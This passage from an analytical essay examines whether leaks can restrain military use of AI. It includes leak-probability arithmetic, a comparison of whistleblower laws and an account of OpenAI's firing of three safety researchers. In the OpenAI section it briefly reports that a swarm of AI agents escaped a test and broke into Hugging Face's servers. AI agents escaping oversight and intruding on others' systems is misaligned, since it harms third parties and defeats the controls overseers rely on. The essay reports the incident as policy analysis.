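The surveillance probably continued. *The Guardian* reported that the unit had moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the August story and, according to sources, planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Microsoft continued its other work for the Israeli military. It also fired at least four employees who had protested the contracts.

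In both cases the pressure fell on a company whose staff and customers could object. The 2024 disclosures about Lavender, a system that the Israeli army runs itself, had no comparable effect. Changing suppliers takes an army time and money and may leave it with a worse product, but this penalty is much lighter than the one in the formal model, where exposure ends all cooperation permanently.

### The arithmetic of secrecy

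Suppose that n people know about a violation and each has a chance q per year of speaking out. If they decide independently, the probability of at least one leak in a year is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

The table applies this to targeting teams of 20 and 2,000 people and to the published contributor lists of three AI models. The team sizes come from Frank Whitworth's comparison of a team using Maven with the targeting cell of 2003, and Baker and colleagues counted the contributors.

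| Group | People | Chance of a leak per year if q is 1 in 1,000 | If q is 4 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-aided targeting team | 20 | 2% | Under 0.01% |
| Contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 (without Microsoft staff) | 287 | 25% | 0.1% |
| Contributors to Meta's Llama 3 | 529 | 41% | 0.2% |
| Contributors to Google's Gemini | 1,254 | 71% | 0.5% |
| Targeting cell of 2003 | 2,000 | 86% | 0.8% |

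With q at 1 in 1,000, the large cell of 2,000 people would probably have a leak within a year, while the small team of 20 would have an even chance of keeping its secret for 34 years. For the team to be as likely to leak within a year as the cell, each member would have to be about 95 times as likely to speak. Software that makes human review more hurried may therefore also remove most of the people who could report it.

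The figure of 1 in 1,000 is only an assumption. The physicist David Robert Grimes estimated the lower figure in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016) from three exposed secrets: the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance, the Tuskegee syphilis study and faulty forensic work at the FBI. Grimes wanted to show that large conspiracies fail, so he chose the estimate most favourable to the conspirators.

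Critics object that Grimes used only secrets that had been exposed, which makes leaks look too common. He also counted large workforces as insiders, although few of those people knew the secret, and this makes each real insider seem less likely to leak. The two errors push the estimated leak rate in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. Very low rates seem possible, since Biopreparat, part of the Soviet biological weapons programme, employed tens of thousands of people for about 16 years before its first senior defector left.

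Insiders also don't decide independently, because they share commanders, loyalties and fears. If there is a 50% chance that a unit's culture keeps everyone silent, and otherwise each member has a 2 in 1,000 chance of speaking out per year, the average is still 1 in 1,000. But the large cell's chance of a leak falls from 86% to 49%, while the small team's stays at about 2%. Shared loyalty therefore removes much of a large group's disadvantage in keeping secrets. A first disclosure can also encourage others to come forward, as it did at Google, though this affects how much comes out more than whether anything does.

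It is also unclear whom to count, because a team of 20 depends on people outside it, such as programmers, cloud engineers, military lawyers and the officers who receive its target lists. As software spreads through an army, more people know that it exists, but fewer may know how a particular target was approved. This would help explain why outsiders have learned about Maven and Lavender in general but hardly ever about their role in a single strike.

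In the formal model's first example, a norm held if the others caught at least 11% of violations. With q at 1 in 1,000, about 117 people would have to know of a violation for the chance of a leak to reach 11%, even if every leak were complete and everyone believed it.

### What the law protects

Existing laws protect some insiders at AI companies, but they do little for people who know how an army uses AI.

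| Rules | Whom they protect | Where people can report | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees of leading AI developers who assess or manage the gravest risks | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or managers with power to act | Journalists, outside experts and lawful activity by the federal government |
| The EU's whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 | Current and former staff, contractors and job applicants | Their employer or an authority; the public in some cases | Military and national security uses, and classified information |
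| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025 | Employees and contractors | Federal agencies, Congress or their employer | Journalists; it is not law |
| US rules on classified work | Intelligence staff, service members and many contractors | Inspectors general and certain members of Congress | Anyone not cleared to receive the secret |

SB 53 mainly concerns catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries with a biological weapon. It also protects people who report that a developer broke the act's transparency rules. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the inquiry. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove that it would have dismissed them anyway.

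The EU directive protects public disclosure more broadly. Someone who has reported to an authority can go public if the authority takes no appropriate action within a set period, usually three months. In an emergency, the person can go public at once. But the AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes, so it would not help an engineer who reported a European army's targeting software.

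The American bill is broader than SB 53. It would protect reports about any violation of federal law involving AI, and about serious dangers to public safety or national security that a company had failed to address. It would also stop employers from using confidentiality agreements to remove these protections.

Suppose an engineer at an AI company learns that the Pentagon has put the company's model in a weapon that needs no operator. This would break the company's contract but perhaps no law. SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. If the details are classified, the engineer can lawfully tell an inspector general, who may investigate but must keep the details secret. The report could lead the Pentagon to correct its conduct, but other states would not learn of the violation, so it would not damage the reputation of the United States.

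An engineer who went to a newspaper would risk prosecution under the Espionage Act, which does not let defendants argue that the disclosure served the public. Daniel Hale, a former US Air Force intelligence analyst, received a 45-month prison sentence in 2021 for leaking documents about American drone strikes. The documents showed that nearly 90% of the people killed in one five-month period of an operation in Afghanistan were not the intended targets. Governments have good reasons to punish some leaks, since a leaked list of targets or sources can get people killed, but the penalties also deter people from exposing wrongdoing.

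### The OpenAI dismissals

A dispute at OpenAI grew out of an incident the company revealed in July 2026, in which a swarm of its AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate.

According to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026), OpenAI announced on 1 October that the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had left after an investigation found that they had broken the company's rules on sensitive information. The three responded with a public letter, and ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides' accounts.

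OpenAI said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and the letter said that he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. He believed that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

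Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking model designs to an outside expert. The company had reason to worry about spying, according to the article, because an OpenAI engineer had earlier been arrested and accused of bugging a room where executives met. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, identifies the expert as Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research. OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that their chats with Greenblatt were set to delete automatically. The three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company.

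Deleted messages are consistent with both accounts, since people who leak designs delete their messages, but so do people who discuss their employer's safety problems and fear for their jobs. OpenAI has not said publicly what the researchers shared, and the researchers can't easily prove that they shared nothing confidential. It would help if an independent person accepted by both sides could examine OpenAI's evidence in private.

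Whichever account is right, SB 53 probably would not have covered these conversations, because neither METR nor Greenblatt is among the recipients it lists. Woo and Palazzolo (2024), in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, reported that OpenAI had already dismissed two other researchers for alleged leaking, at least one of them from its safety team.

The three researchers feared that the company's statements about the case had discouraged open disagreement over safety. If the dismissals halved q from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, the yearly chance of a leak at a company with 1,254 insiders would fall from 71% to 47%.

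On 29 October, 20 Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and whether it had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. Constantin reports that their letter also said two employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI did not mention the warning when it answered the lawmakers' earlier questions in August, and the lawmakers learned of it from *The New York Times*.

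### Selective and unverifiable leaks

People leak what shocks them or serves their interests, as the anonymous officials who described the Minab strike may have done. Insiders are unlikely to report something they consider normal. If everyone in a unit thinks 20 seconds is enough to check a target, nobody will feel the need to tell a journalist. Leaks therefore depend on some insiders already believing in the norm.

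Many disclosures are also hard to check. In 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter saying that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risks. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that the signatories offered few details. The agreements could explain the lack of detail, but it still left readers with little to verify.

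Documents are better evidence than general warnings, but people can forge them. A government could even plant a false log to discredit its critics when the forgery came to light. Sealed logs would help because the outside body holding the hashes could check whether a leaked record was genuine without asking the army. This would expose forgeries and stop the army from dismissing real documents as fake. A single leaked record would then be far more damaging, which gives armies a reason to refuse to seal their logs.

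### Closed states

Leaks are likely to be rarer where the state controls the press and can punish a whistleblower's family. Rotblat addressed this problem using Saddam Hussein's Iraq as an example. He argued that if Iraq refused to join the treaty, other states would take this as a sign that it wanted the bomb and impose sanctions. If it joined, it would have to accept monitoring offices on its territory, where citizens could report violations. Inspectors would need only a few genuine reports to start an investigation.

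The argument depends on a nearly universal treaty with strong enforcement, which AI norms lack. Even with such a treaty, a citizen of a police state who was seen entering a monitoring office would be at serious risk. The regular meetings that Baker and colleagues propose are safer because every employee attends, so nobody stands out.

For now, the difference between open and closed states could be large. Suppose 2,000 people know about a violation in each of two countries, and q, each person's yearly chance of leaking it, is 1 in 1,000 in one country and 4 in a million in the other. The yearly chance of a leak is then 86% in the first country and 0.8% in the second. A norm enforced mainly by leaks would restrain the more open country and have little effect on its rival. The open country's generals could fairly complain, and its government might respond by telling fewer people how it uses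 AI.

Intelligence agencies can obtain some of the missing evidence by recruiting sources inside closed states. But publishing what a source has told them may get that person killed, so governments often share the information only with close allies.
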